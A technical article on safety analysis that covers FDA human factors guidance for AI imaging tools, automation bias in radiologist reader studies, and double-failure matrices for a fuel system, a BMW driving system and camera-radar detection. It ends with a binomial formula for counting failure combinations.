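Risk analysis for medical devices normally combines the probability of harm with its severity. For use errors, FDA considers severity more meaningful, because probabilities are very difficult to determine and many errors are discovered only by watching users at work. A team cannot score the occurrence of an error it has not thought of, and if it guesses too low a score for a known error, it may drop a potentially fatal one from the analysis. MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, gives the example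 of a needlestick injury that transmits HIV to a caregiver. Designers should consider ways to prevent this injury even if it seems highly unlikely.

User tests are too small to measure rare errors, so they do not solve the problem. Suppose 15 radiologists each perform a task once. An error that one radiologist in ten would make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, but an error that one in 100 would make has only a 14% chance. Such a test is much better for identifying the kinds of errors people make than for estimating how often they make them.

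However, ranking by severity alone does little to set priorities in emergency medicine, because nearly every misunderstanding could seriously harm someone, so most rows end up critical. It also can't show whether a new model has made an old error more common.

### What FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

FDA's general rules on human factors also apply to devices with AI. In May 2026, FDA issued final guidance on the human factors evidence that companies should include when they apply to sell a device. According to the Federal Register notice *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), the guidance is not binding, and FDA generally does not expect the new information in applications received before August 2026.

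Lenz (2026) reports in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that the 2022 draft required a company to submit a validation test if its risk analysis found a critical task in a new device. The main change in the final guidance is that the company also considers how long people have used similar interfaces, how complex the interface is and how well existing controls work, and may conclude that it need not submit a test.

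This could matter for AI because an outline around a suspicious area on a scan is a simple, familiar interface, even if the model that draws it is new and makes unfamiliar mistakes. A company might cite the outline's history to argue that it has nothing to submit. Lenz advises companies to have the results ready anyway, since FDA reviewers usually expect them.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more specific but still a draft. In it, FDA recommends that companies analyse "knowledge tasks", such as interpreting a result, and the risks of missing or unclear information. FDA notes that users often cannot check a complex network's recommendation themselves. Checking is harder when they have little training or must act urgently, or when updates change the model. The 2016 guidance concentrates on serious harm, whereas the draft covers any risk from misinterpretation.

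For tools that help clinicians interpret images, the FDA typically relies on reader studies, which compare how well clinicians perform with and without the tool. This is a sensible test of the person and the model together, but average performance can improve while one dangerous type of error becomes more common.

MedTech Dive reported that the director of FDA's device centre said in April 2026 that it still planned to finalise the draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's proposed risk framework, which has one axis for how independently the device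 acts and one for how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output, but again none for how likely people are to rely on it.

### A radiologist reading head scans

Suppose an emergency department uses a model to check adults' head scans for bleeding. The model labels each scan "bleeding suspected" or "no bleeding found" and outlines any suspicious area. If the label is "bleeding suspected", the model also adds an alert to the radiologist's list of waiting scans. The radiologist makes the final decision.

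| Task | Perceive | Understand | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to alerts | Notice the alert on the list | Realise that this scan is urgent | Open it first |
| Check that the tool suits the patient | See the patient's age | Know that the tool is for adults | Ignore its output for a child |
| Judge the suggestion | See the label, the outline and the scan itself | Decide whether the scan supports the label | Accept or reject the suggestion |

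The team then lists the use errors. The severity scores are illustrative and use the same ten-point scale as the plain table.

| Use error | Where it starts | Possible cause | Harm | Severity | Control to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong "no bleeding found" | Understanding | The bleed is faint and the tool is usually right | The patient goes home with an untreated bleed | 10 | Hide the label until the radiologist has recorded a finding |
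| Accepts a wrong "bleeding suspected" | Understanding | A harmless bright spot looks like blood inside the outline | A stroke patient does not get clot-dissolving treatment | 9 | Show the scan without the outline first |
| Rejects a right "bleeding suspected" | Understanding | The tool has raised many false alarms | The bleed goes untreated | 10 | Send disagreements to a second radiologist |
| Misses an alert | Perceiving | The alert is one small icon among many | The scan waits for hours | 9 | Page someone if nobody opens the scan |
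| Relies on the tool for a six-year-old | Understanding | Nothing on the screen mentions the age limit | The tool overlooks an injury that was absent from its training data | 10 | Block the tool for patients under 18 |

All five errors occur in critical tasks, so severity does little to distinguish them. The controls also need testing, because they can cause new errors. Staff who receive extra pages could learn to ignore them. FDA warns that poorly designed visual explanations can significantly mislead users, and this could apply to the outline.

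Whether accepting a wrong suggestion counts as a use error depends on what the manufacturer expected the user to do. If the manual tells radiologists to verify every label, every model error they fail to correct is formally also a use error, and the company can list the manual as its control. The manual would be a weak control, because instructions may not be at hand and people forget their training. For these reasons, FDA considers design changes usually more effective than labelling or training. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is also asking whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes an output for patients any less directive.

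The last row applies to more than age. FDA's 2025 draft describes a hypothetical heart-screening tool that detects 87% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 83% of those without it. In the example's data, 20% of patients have the disease, and 56% of positive results are right. If a hospital used the tool on a population in which 2% had the disease, fewer than 10% of positive results would be right, even if the detection and clearance rates stayed the same. A doctor who had learned to trust positive results in the first population would be wrong to trust them in the second.

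### Two failures that depend on each other

Missing an alert and rejecting a correct suggestion are single failures, because the model's output was correct and only the person erred. Accepting a wrong suggestion involves two failures, one by the model and one by the person, so the single-failure table handles it as badly as two detectors missing the same pedestrian.

Suppose the model mislabels 5% of scans, and the radiologist would misread 5% without it. If the two failed independently, both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of scans, or 25 in 10,000. But the radiologist sees the label before deciding, so the right calculation, as for any two dependent failures, uses a conditional probability:

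P(wrong label gets through) = P(model wrong) × P(person accepts, given that the model is wrong).

If radiologists accept 60% of wrong labels, the result is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 300 in 10,000, twelve times as many.

The difference can determine whether the tool is worth having. If radiologists also reject 2% of correct labels, this adds 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 to the error rate. The team that assumed independence would expect a total of about 2.2%, less than half the radiologist's own 5%. The actual rate would be 4.9%, so the tool would barely reduce errors.

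The failures depend on each other in two ways. The label can influence the radiologist, and some scans are difficult for both the model and the radiologist. If the model misses a faint bleed, a radiologist who never sees the label may well miss it too. Hiding the label until the radiologist has recorded a finding reduces its influence but doesn't make those scans easier, so it would probably not bring the rate down to 25 in 10,000.

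### Reader studies with wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

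| Readers | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced readers were therefore wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Entering 55% or 80% as the acceptance rate in an FMEA would still be a mistake, because a reader can give a wrong rating that differs from the suggestion, and a rating that is one category off may not change the patient's treatment.

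*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, addresses both problems. The researchers counted automation bias only when the trainee's answer matched the wrong suggestion, and they grouped the categories by what should happen to the patient. They also scored the category and the recommended treatment separately. This corresponds to the division between understanding and acting, since a trainee can choose the right category and still recommend the wrong next step.

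In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), the same nine readers saw the same 20 scans with and without the AI's markings, so the AI's influence on readers can be separated from the difficulty of scans that are hard for both. Some scans had false markings, which pointed to harmless structures that resemble an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers reported at least some suspicion on those scans, calculated from the paper's counts of scans rated unremarkable.

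| Readers | Suspicious without AI | Suspicious with a false marking |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 of 30 (37%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Moderately experienced | 12 of 30 (40%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Very experienced | 11 of 30 (37%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |

Readers reported some suspicion in more than a third of the readings before they saw any marking, so shared difficulty alone raises the second factor far above 5%. The false markings roughly doubled this rate for inexperienced readers and did not change it for very experienced ones. The percentages are rough because each group had only 30 readings, and a reader who reports some suspicion has not yet made a diagnosis. Still, the result suggests that an FMEA should have separate rows for trainees and senior radiologists, at least for false alarms.

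It also conflicts with the mammography study, where experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The tasks differ too much to be sure why, but one possible reason is that an experienced reader can inspect a marked artery and recognise a harmless structure, whereas a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole image.

An average gain in accuracy can hide the cases in which AI feedback makes people less accurate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), students interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. If a model with the same effects were wrong on 5% of images, the students' overall accuracy would still rise by about 12 points. A reader study that reported only this average would show a benefit, but the FMEA would still need a row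 for the images on which the AI made students less accurate.

Warning people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for ultrasound specialists, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after such a warning. The controlled evidence in the review comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. No comparable experiment has given ultrasound specialists wrong suggestions during live scanning, so a team with an ultrasound tool would have to run its own.

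### When readers correct the model

People do not always defer to a model. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined screening in which a second reader reviews the first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high for AI opinions as for human ones. For example, if second readers corrected half of the wrong human opinions, they would correct about two-thirds of the wrong AI ones.

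Even so, final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%). The AI detected as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. The second factor in the formula above was lower, but not by enough to offset the higher first factor. A team that trains its radiologists to be sceptical could lose the benefit if it also installs a model that is wrong more often.

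*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested an AI on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones fracture easily. In 86 cases, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of these (88%). This figure doesn't measure how often radiologists accept wrong suggestions, because a case in which most of them did so would not be among the 86.

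In the same study, the radiologists agreed with one another more when they used the AI. Their agreement on whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the increase may be because more of them were right, but the AI may also have led them to the same mistakes. If it did, a second radiologist with the same tool is a weaker safeguard than the FMEA suggests.

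Disagreement with the AI is less reassuring in mammography. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), from Singapore, recorded whether the reader or the AI was right when they disagreed. Consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements with the AI and junior residents in 33%. In about half of the consultants' disagreements, the AI correctly identified a cancer that the consultant had missed. Readers who disagreed did not necessarily reject the AI's suggestion, since they may not have weighed it, but readers who overruled the model whenever in doubt would clearly miss cancers.

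*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by radiology societies, treats both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, as risks. Algorithmic aversion means rejecting useful information because it comes from an algorithm. The FMEA therefore needs a row for each risk, and the team should check every control against both. For example, hiding the label until the radiologist has recorded a finding may reduce acceptance of wrong labels but could make radiologists reluctant to change their minds when the label is right.

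*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) provides some evidence on that order of reading. Ten residents read mammograms alone and then saw the AI's output. They changed their category in 9.7% of readings, and the share of suspicious cases they identified rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. The reference was expert opinion, so the increase does not show that they found more cancers. The 9.7% includes readings where the residents already agreed with the AI, so little can be inferred from it about how often they would accept a wrong suggestion.

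### Trust and skill over months of use

A row in the FMEA holds only one acceptance rate, but the rate can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the model misses a bleed in one scan out of 200. A radiologist who reads 20 scans a day will see such a miss about once every ten working days, and may not learn of it unless the patient returns. After several months without a noticed error, she may look less carefully at scans labelled "no bleeding found". If her acceptance of wrong labels rises from 30% to 60%, twice as many misses will go uncorrected.

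False alarms can instead lower trust. If most alerts are false, radiologists may open them later or reject them faster, which makes the failures in two other rows of the table more likely. The net effect depends on what each radiologist has seen, so two radiologists with the same training and the same tool can have different failure rates.

A radiologist who almost always reads with the tool gets less practice at finding faint bleeds unaided, so her skill may also decline. If it did, she would recognise fewer of the model's errors and perform worse when the tool was unavailable. A reader study that lasts a few sessions cannot detect this. Researchers would have to test the same radiologists without the tool before and after months of use, and compare them with colleagues who had not used it, since staff and patients change over the same period.

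With conversational tools, the list of user tasks can change during a conversation. FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility that a system becomes more directive as the conversation continues, so a patient who began by asking for information may end up following instructions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, although the studies it covers did not test this directly.

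A hospital can keep the row up to date by measuring acceptance after installation. For complex devices, FDA gives the example of a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. The hospital could also slip old scans with known wrong labels into the radiologists' training sessions every few months and count how many of the wrong labels they accept. It should use only a few such scans, because a radiologist who expects wrong labels will check more carefully than she does on an ordinary night shift.

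## The double-failure matrix

A double-failure matrix lists every failure mode across the top and again down the side, so each cell represents a pair of failures. It includes cases that have no row in the single-failure table, such as a radiologist accepting a wrong label or two detectors missing the same pedestrian.

Vesely and colleagues describe the double-failure matrix in their 1981 handbook. Each diagonal cell gives the effect of a single failure, and every other cell gives the effect of two failures together. For each single failure, the analyst then counts how many second failures would make the combined effect critical or catastrophic. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the 1981 handbook became the leading source on fault trees, but only about five of its pages cover the matrix. Vesely and colleagues consider the matrix feasible only for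 fairly simple systems.

### The NERVA categories

An ordinary severity scale fits the matrix poorly because the category of a failure depends on what else has failed. The handbook's basic scale runs from negligible through marginal and critical to catastrophic. Losing one of two redundant pumps counts as marginal because the other can do the work, but losing the second pump after the first has failed is critical.

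NERVA, an American project to build a nuclear rocket engine, dealt with this by splitting the marginal category according to what a second failure would do.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Negligible |
| IIA | A second failure would make the situation critical |
| IIB | A second failure would make it catastrophic |
| IIC | The effect depends on the situation |
| III | Critical: the crew or controllers must abort the mission |
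| IV | Catastrophic |

The handbook's example for IIC is the loss of all backup power on a site, which does no harm while the outside supply lasts.

A nuclear rocket is expensive to test and dangerous when it fails. Rawlins and Thomas (2023) report in *Reliability Assessment of Nuclear Thermal Engine Configuration and Health Monitoring System* that by 1961 safety and reliability were the project's overriding considerations, and that this pushed the design towards fewer catastrophic failure modes. Categories IIA and IIB help with this by identifying failures that are harmless now but would become catastrophic if one more failure occurred.

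They are useful only if someone notices the first failure in time to act. Aerojet Nuclear Systems Company's *Performance/Design and Qualification Requirements for Engine, NERVA, 75K, Full Flow*, from 1970, required at least two independent circuits to detect and warn of any failure in categories II to IV. It also required engineers to identify combinations of failures that led to category III or IV. Its categories differ slightly from the handbook's. It does not subdivide category II, and it splits category III by whether the engine can still run on one of its two propellant feed lines or in an emergency mode with at least 30,000 of its 75,000 pounds of thrust.

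### A fuel system with four valves

The handbook's worked example is a fuel supply that feeds a motor through two parallel lines. Line A has a block valve (BVA) followed by a control valve (CVA), and line B has BVB followed by CVB. Each valve can fail open or closed, which gives eight failure modes. Eight modes form 28 pairs, but four of these require one valve to fail both open and closed at once, so 24 are possible.

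The system can fail either by not supplying fuel when the motor needs it, which is catastrophic (IV), or by leaving no way to shut the flow off, which is critical (III). Two rules are enough to fill in the whole matrix. Fuel stops only when both lines are blocked, and one closed valve blocks a line. The flow cannot be shut off when both valves in the same line are stuck open.

| | BVA open | BVA closed | CVA open | CVA closed | BVB open | BVB closed | CVB open | CVB closed |
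|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVA open | IIA, one way | – | III | IIB | IIA | IIA/IIB | IIA | IIA/IIB |
| BVA closed | – | IIB, two ways | IIB | IIB | IIA/IIB | IV | IIA/IIB | IV |
| CVA open | III | IIB | IIA, one way | – | IIA | IIA/IIB | IIA | IIA/IIB |
| CVA closed | IIB | IIB | – | IIB, two ways | IIA/IIB | IV | IIA/IIB | IV |
| BVB open | IIA | IIA/IIB | IIA | IIA/IIB | IIA, one way | – | III | IIB |
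| BVB closed | IIA/IIB | IV | IIA/IIB | IV | – | IIB, two ways | IIB | IIB |
| CVB open | IIA | IIA/IIB | IIA | IIA/IIB | III | IIB | IIA, one way | – |
| CVB closed | IIA/IIB | IV | IIA/IIB | IV | IIB | IIB | – | IIB, two ways |

If BVA sticks open, the operators can still stop the flow in line A with CVA. They lose that option only if CVA sticks open too, so the diagonal cell reads "IIA, one way". If BVA sticks closed, all the fuel has to come through line B, so there are two ways to a catastrophe, because either BVB or CVB could block that line.

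In a cell off the diagonal, IIA or IIB means that the two failures have not yet caused serious harm, and the category indicates what a third failure would do. For example, if BVA is stuck open and BVB is stuck closed, the motor depends entirely on CVA. The flow cannot be stopped if CVA sticks open, and it stops if CVA sticks closed, so the cell contains both categories.

### Why the handbook's totals are twice the number of pairs

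Vesely and colleagues add up the ways on the diagonal and get four ways to reach category III and eight to reach category IV. The matrix contains only half as many dangerous pairs:

- Category III: BVA and CVA both open; BVB and CVB both open.
- Category IV: BVA and BVB both closed; BVA and CVB both closed; CVA and BVB both closed; CVA and CVB both closed.

The totals are higher because each pair appears under both of its members. For example, the combination of BVA closed and BVB closed is one of the two ways listed under BVA closed and is also listed under BVB closed.

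Counting each pair twice does no harm when an engineer compares two designs, since both totals are doubled, but it matters if someone multiplies the total by a probability. Suppose each valve has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of sticking closed during a mission. The four pairs then give a chance of about four in a million of losing the fuel, whereas using the handbook's total of eight would give eight in a million. Counting both orders would be right only if "BVA, then BVB" and "BVB, then BVA" were different events with different effects, but for these valves they are the same event.

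### A fifth valve

The handbook compares this system with an alternative in which a pipe joins the two lines between their block valves and control valves. This pipe contains a cross-connecting valve, BVX, which lets fuel enter through one line and leave through the other. If BVA and CVB are both stuck closed, fuel can still flow through BVB, BVX and then CVA.

The cross-connection removes two of the four catastrophic pairs. In one of the remaining pairs, both block valves are closed, so no fuel enters. In the other, both control valves are closed, so no fuel leaves. The handbook's count for category IV therefore falls from eight to four, while its count for category III stays at four. Vesely and colleagues conclude that the second design is better by this criterion.

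They fill in only the diagonal for the new design, and the diagram reveals two more ways to lose the fuel:

- BVA, CVB and BVX all closed.
- CVA, BVB and BVX all closed.

Each requires all three of its failures. A full matrix of pairs would not reveal them either. The cell for BVA closed and CVB closed would read IIB whether or not BVX could fail, because a third failure, BVB sticking closed, would already stop the fuel.

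The handbook puts both failures of BVX in category I, negligible. This follows the rules of the matrix, because no second failure after either one would be critical or catastrophic. But if BVX is stuck closed, the system is back to the original design, with all four catastrophic pairs. A BVX failure is also the easiest to overlook if operators rarely use the valve.

How much this matters depends on the failure rates. If each valve has the same one in 1,000 chance of failing, the two triples add two in a billion to a risk of two in a million, which an engineer can ignore. If BVX had seized unnoticed in one mission out of ten, the triples would add a tenth to the risk. The calculation also assumes that a person or control software recognises the blockage and opens BVX in time, and the matrix has no column for that.

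### First and second faults in a BMW

A more recent matrix comes from *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020), which analysed a BMW system that was already in road testing. The system must keep the car driving after a failure because the driver may not be watching the road. It has a nominal channel and a fallback channel, each with its own sensors, controllers, brakes and steering. Software called arbitration logic decides which parts drive the car.

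The normal mode has three fallbacks. In mode 1, the nominal channel carries on after a failure in the fallback channel. In mode 2, the fallback controllers use the primary brakes and steering, which can do more than the backups. In mode 3, the fallback channel drives alone. Each cell gives the mode that the logic should choose. This is a small excerpt:

| First fault | Second fault: primary steering | Second fault: fallback power supply |
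|---|---|---|
| Primary steering | Mode 3 | Inactive |
| Fallback power supply | Inactive | Mode 1 |

As in the handbook, the diagonal holds single failures. The full matrix is not symmetric, although these four cells are. Schmid and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the priority given to the primary brakes and steering, and add that some functions, such as emergency braking, might respond only to a certain order of events. Suppose a car starts an emergency stop as soon as its steering fails, and the brake command travels over a data bus. If the steering fails first, the car is already slowing down when the bus fails, but if the bus fails first, the command may never arrive. The two orders need separate cells, so the 48 failures in the full matrix give 48 × 47 = 2,256 ordered pairs, compared with 1,128 if order did not matter.

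The time between the failures also matters. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020), a companion paper on the same project, describes a control unit that stops receiving a signal and assumes the sender's last known state for three 10-millisecond cycles before it reacts. A second failure within those 30 milliseconds therefore occurs before the system has responded to the first.

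Schmid and colleagues limit the delay between the two failures to the fault-tolerant time interval, the time a car has to reach a safe state before a failure becomes critical. For switching to a fallback, this is 200 milliseconds, and the second failure can occur at any moment up to that limit. Presumably they assume that the car has settled into its fallback mode by then, so delaying the second failure further would change nothing. That is plausible for arbitration logic, which should settle quickly, but much less plausible for a vehicle approaching a pedestrian.

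Fritzsch and colleagues found that the specification did not fully settle whether the order of the two failures mattered, whether they had to overlap, or for how long. They agreed to assume that each failure occurs once and can last for any length of time, that the order matters, and that an overlap makes no difference to the target mode. For a smaller version with 42 failures, they report 1,806 runs, the sum of 42 single failures and 42 × 42 combinations. This appears to count the single failures on the diagonal twice, since the matrix has only 1,764 cells.

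A team could fill in the target modes by hand, but would struggle to check that the logic reaches them for every possible timing. Schmid and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of states in a model. Checking the double failures took seven days. The one flaw it found was that two driving modes could be active at once, given particular timing while a communication bus was recovering. The target mode in a cell would not have revealed this, because the flaw lay in the transition. In the model, all units calculated in step, which real control units do not do, so the check could have missed other timing faults.

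The analysis stops at two failures because Schmid and colleagues read ISO 26262 as treating combinations of more than two failures as safe unless the safety concept requires otherwise. Pairs need an assessment of how likely they are and whether the failures depend on each other. The car does not have to survive every pair, so "inactive" is an acceptable entry, but the specification should state what happens.

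This is a reasonable limit for independent hardware failures, as the triples in the fuel system show. It is less reasonable where one condition can cause several failures at once. Schmid and colleagues assume that other measures prevent dependent failures, but nobody has good grounds for assuming this about a camera detector, a radar detector and a motion predictor that all perform badly around half-hidden pedestrians.

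### Camera and radar in one matrix

In the six-component vehicle example, a pedestrian stands 40 metres ahead and 40 centimetres inside the vehicle's path, on the side nearest the pavement. The tracker lists any object that either detector reports. If the two detectors report objects within three metres of each other, the tracker treats them as one object and averages their positions. If only one detector reports an object, the tracker also records a warning. The planner brakes for any object whose listed position is inside the vehicle's path.

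In the table, the camera detector fails first and the radar detector second. A ghost is a false object 10 metres nearer to the vehicle than the pedestrian, and it stays on the list until the vehicle stops. "Misplaced" means one metre to the side, always towards the pavement for the camera and in either direction for the radar.

| Camera detector | Radar works | Radar misses her | Radar adds a ghost | Radar misplaces her |
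|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses her | Brakes for her; warning | Hits her; no warning | Brakes for the ghost; warning | Depends on the direction; warning |
| Adds a ghost | Brakes for the ghost; warning | Brakes for the ghost; warning | Brakes for a ghost; no warning if both are in the same place | Brakes for the ghost; warning |
| Misplaces her | Hits her; no warning | Hits her; warning | Brakes for the ghost; warning | Depends on the direction; no warning |

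The bottom row contains the clearest case of masking, in which a second failure hides the first. If the camera detector misplaces the pedestrian and the radar works, the average position is half a metre off. Her estimated position is then 10 centimetres outside the path, so the vehicle does not stop and hits her. If the radar also adds a ghost, the vehicle stops for the ghost and she is safe. A test driver would report unnecessary braking, and an engineer who removed only the ghost would bring back the collision.

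Masking can be even harder to notice when two errors cancel. If the radar places the pedestrian a metre too far from the pavement, the average position is exactly right and the vehicle brakes normally without a warning. Recalibrating only the radar would then make the vehicle more dangerous.

A second failure can also hide the evidence of the first while leaving the danger in place. If only the camera detector misses the pedestrian, the warning gives engineers a reason to look at the recording. If the radar misses her too, neither list includes her and there is no warning. The radar's failure removes both the backup and the only sign that it was needed. A team that estimated the camera's miss rate from these warnings would leave out the misses that end in a collision.

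Because one failure can mask another, engineers cannot safely skip every pair that contains a failure they already rate as catastrophic, on the assumption that two failures are always at least as bad as one. Skipping these pairs would save work on rating severity, but engineers would not learn that a ghost object can hide an error in a pedestrian's estimated position during road tests.

### Discrete states and fixed effects

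The fuel matrix works because it gives each valve two failed states and the diagram determines the effect of every pair. Even here, two states are a simplification, because the handbook's control valves can be partly open and one could stick at 30%. If the other line were blocked, the motor would receive some fuel but perhaps too little, and the matrix has no cell for that.

Schmid and colleagues reduce the states differently, by treating a corrupted message as a missing one, because control units can detect corruption. Power cuts, broken wires and dead control units also result in a missing signal. This simplification is sensible for arbitration logic, but it leaves out an object list that arrives on time and uncorrupted with a pedestrian missing from it. The logic can respond to a failed function only if something reports the failure. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that an undetected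 failure in normal operation leads directly to a loss.

The detectors can fail in too many ways to list as a small set of states. "Misplaced" covers every distance and direction, and two nearly equal errors can have very different effects. For the pedestrian in the example, a camera error of 70 centimetres shifts the average by 35 and the vehicle brakes, but an error of 90 centimetres shifts it by 45 and the vehicle hits her. If she stood 20 centimetres inside the path, an error of just over 40 centimetres would cause a collision. The ghost column also applies only if the ghost lasts until the vehicle stops. If it vanished after three images, the vehicle would speed up again.

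A valve cannot be stuck open and stuck closed at the same time, so the fuel matrix has dashes in the cells that pair two failure modes of the same component. A matrix for camera detectors would need entries in those cells, because a detector can miss a pedestrian and report an object that isn't there in the same image.

A team can partly solve this by defining states through their consequences. For example, it could replace "misplaced" with "listed outside the path when she is inside it, for five images in a row". The effect of each cell then varies much less, because the definition already includes the pedestrian's position and the duration. The remaining difficulty is finding out how often the detectors are in these states together. The team cannot learn this from separate tests of the camera and the radar. It needs recordings in which both sensors observed the same pedestrians, including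 enough half-hidden ones at night to count the misses the sensors share.

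## How the number of failure combinations grows and how analysts cut it

A double-failure matrix covers only pairs of failures, and a large system already has too many pairs for a team to discuss. The number of combinations depends on how many components the system has, how many ways each can fail, and how many failures the team considers at once.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a system has n components with m failure modes each, and a component can be in only one failure mode at a time. To form a combination of order k, an analyst chooses which k components fail and then picks one of the m modes for each. The number of combinations is therefore

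C(n, k) × mᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k components from n. The example vehicle has six components with five modes each, so it has 6 × 5 = 30 single failures, 15 × 25 = 375 pairs and 20 × 125 = 2,500 triples. The earlier total of 435 pairs also includes 60 that combine two modes of the same component. The figures below leave these out, although a learned component can sometimes fail in two ways at once.

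If the order in which failures occur matters, as it did for some failures in the BMW system, each pair counts twice and each triple six times. These counts are multiplied again by the number of operating conditions.

| Order of the combination | Combinations | If the order of occurrence matters | In 20 operating conditions | In 20 conditions, if the order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 600 | 600 |
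| 2 | 375 | 750 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 15,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 |

The total number of failure combinations for all orders up to six is 46,655. This is (m + 1)ⁿ − 1, because each of the n = 6 components can work or fail in one of m = 5 ways, and only one of the 6⁶ combinations has no failures.

A system with 1,000 failure modes has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, if any of the modes can occur together. Doubling the number of modes multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of triples by about eight.

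### The cost of computing and the cost of reading

Someone has to work out the effect of each combination and decide what to do about it. If this takes five minutes per combination, one engineer would need about 31 hours for the vehicle's 375 pairs, about five weeks for its 2,500 triples, and about 25 years for the larger system's 499,500 pairs.

Computers can simulate combinations of failures, but Price and Taylor (2002) point out in *Automated multiple failure FMEA* that engineers could not read, understand and act on a complete report on all of them, even if a program produced it. Price (1997) describes a program that took about 0.8 seconds to simulate each combination of failures in car electrics on a computer of the time. At that speed, it would finish 499,500 pairs in less than five days.

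The analysis takes more computation when the timing of failures matters. The BMW model checker took seven days because it searched the possible delays between failures. A driving simulation may take a minute per run, and each run shows the effect of a pair of failures in only one traffic situation. A method that produces a shorter report therefore doesn't necessarily need less computation.

### Keeping only the likely combinations

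Price and Taylor use approximate failure rates to select the most likely failure combinations for simulation, and then filter the results. They applied this method to a range of electrical subsystems and concluded that it works well for subsystems of realistic complexity.

In the 1997 paper, Price counts the possible failure combinations for the exterior lights of a typical car. The circuit has 90 components with 214 single failures between them, which gives 2²¹⁴ − 1, or about 2.6 × 10⁶⁴, combinations. This count includes contradictory cases, such as a wire that is both disconnected and shorted to ground. If each component can fail in only one way at a time, there are at most about 4 × 10⁴⁷ combinations, which is still too many to simulate.

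The program, AutoSteve, multiplies the likelihoods of the failures in each combination and keeps combinations above one in a billion. If each failure has a chance of one in 10,000, it keeps a pair, which has a chance of one in 100 million, but drops a triple, which has a chance of one in a trillion. In the lighting circuit, it kept 6,735 cases, including the 214 single failures. Since 214 failures form 22,791 pairs, it must have removed at least 71% of the pairs and nearly all the larger combinations.

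AutoSteve then simulated the remaining cases in about an hour and a half. For each case, it listed the functions that failed to work and those that worked when they shouldn't. It discarded a pair of failures if their combined effects were the same as those of one failure alone, or were just the effects of both added together. For example, if one failure disables the main headlights and another disables the dipped headlights, an engineer learns nothing from a report that the two together disable both. This left 214 single failures and 128 combinations, or 342 cases in total. At five minutes per case, the reading time falls from about 560 hours to less than 30.

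This filter suits lighting circuits better than driving software because it can discard masked failures. When a radar ghost masks the camera detector's position error, the two failures together have the same effect as the ghost alone, so the filter would remove the pair. Engineers could avoid this by also keeping every pair in which one failure's harmful effect disappears.

The likelihood threshold also removes many combinations only if the components are reliable. If each of the vehicle's 30 failures had a chance of one in 1,000 per encounter with a pedestrian, every pair would have a chance of one in a million, well above the threshold, and would stay in the analysis. Each of the 2,500 triples would have a chance of one in a billion, which is exactly the threshold. A team could raise the threshold, but it would then drop combinations that a large fleet might meet every week.

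In *Dependability Tests Selection Based on the Concept of Layered Networks*, Shchurov and Mařík (2015) apply a similar idea to computer networks. They separate components that have no backup from groups of components that can replace one another, then look for the most important combinations only within those groups. In the vehicle, the two detectors would form such a group, while the planner has no backup.

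For m identical, independent units that each fail with probability q, the chance that exactly k have failed is

C(m, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

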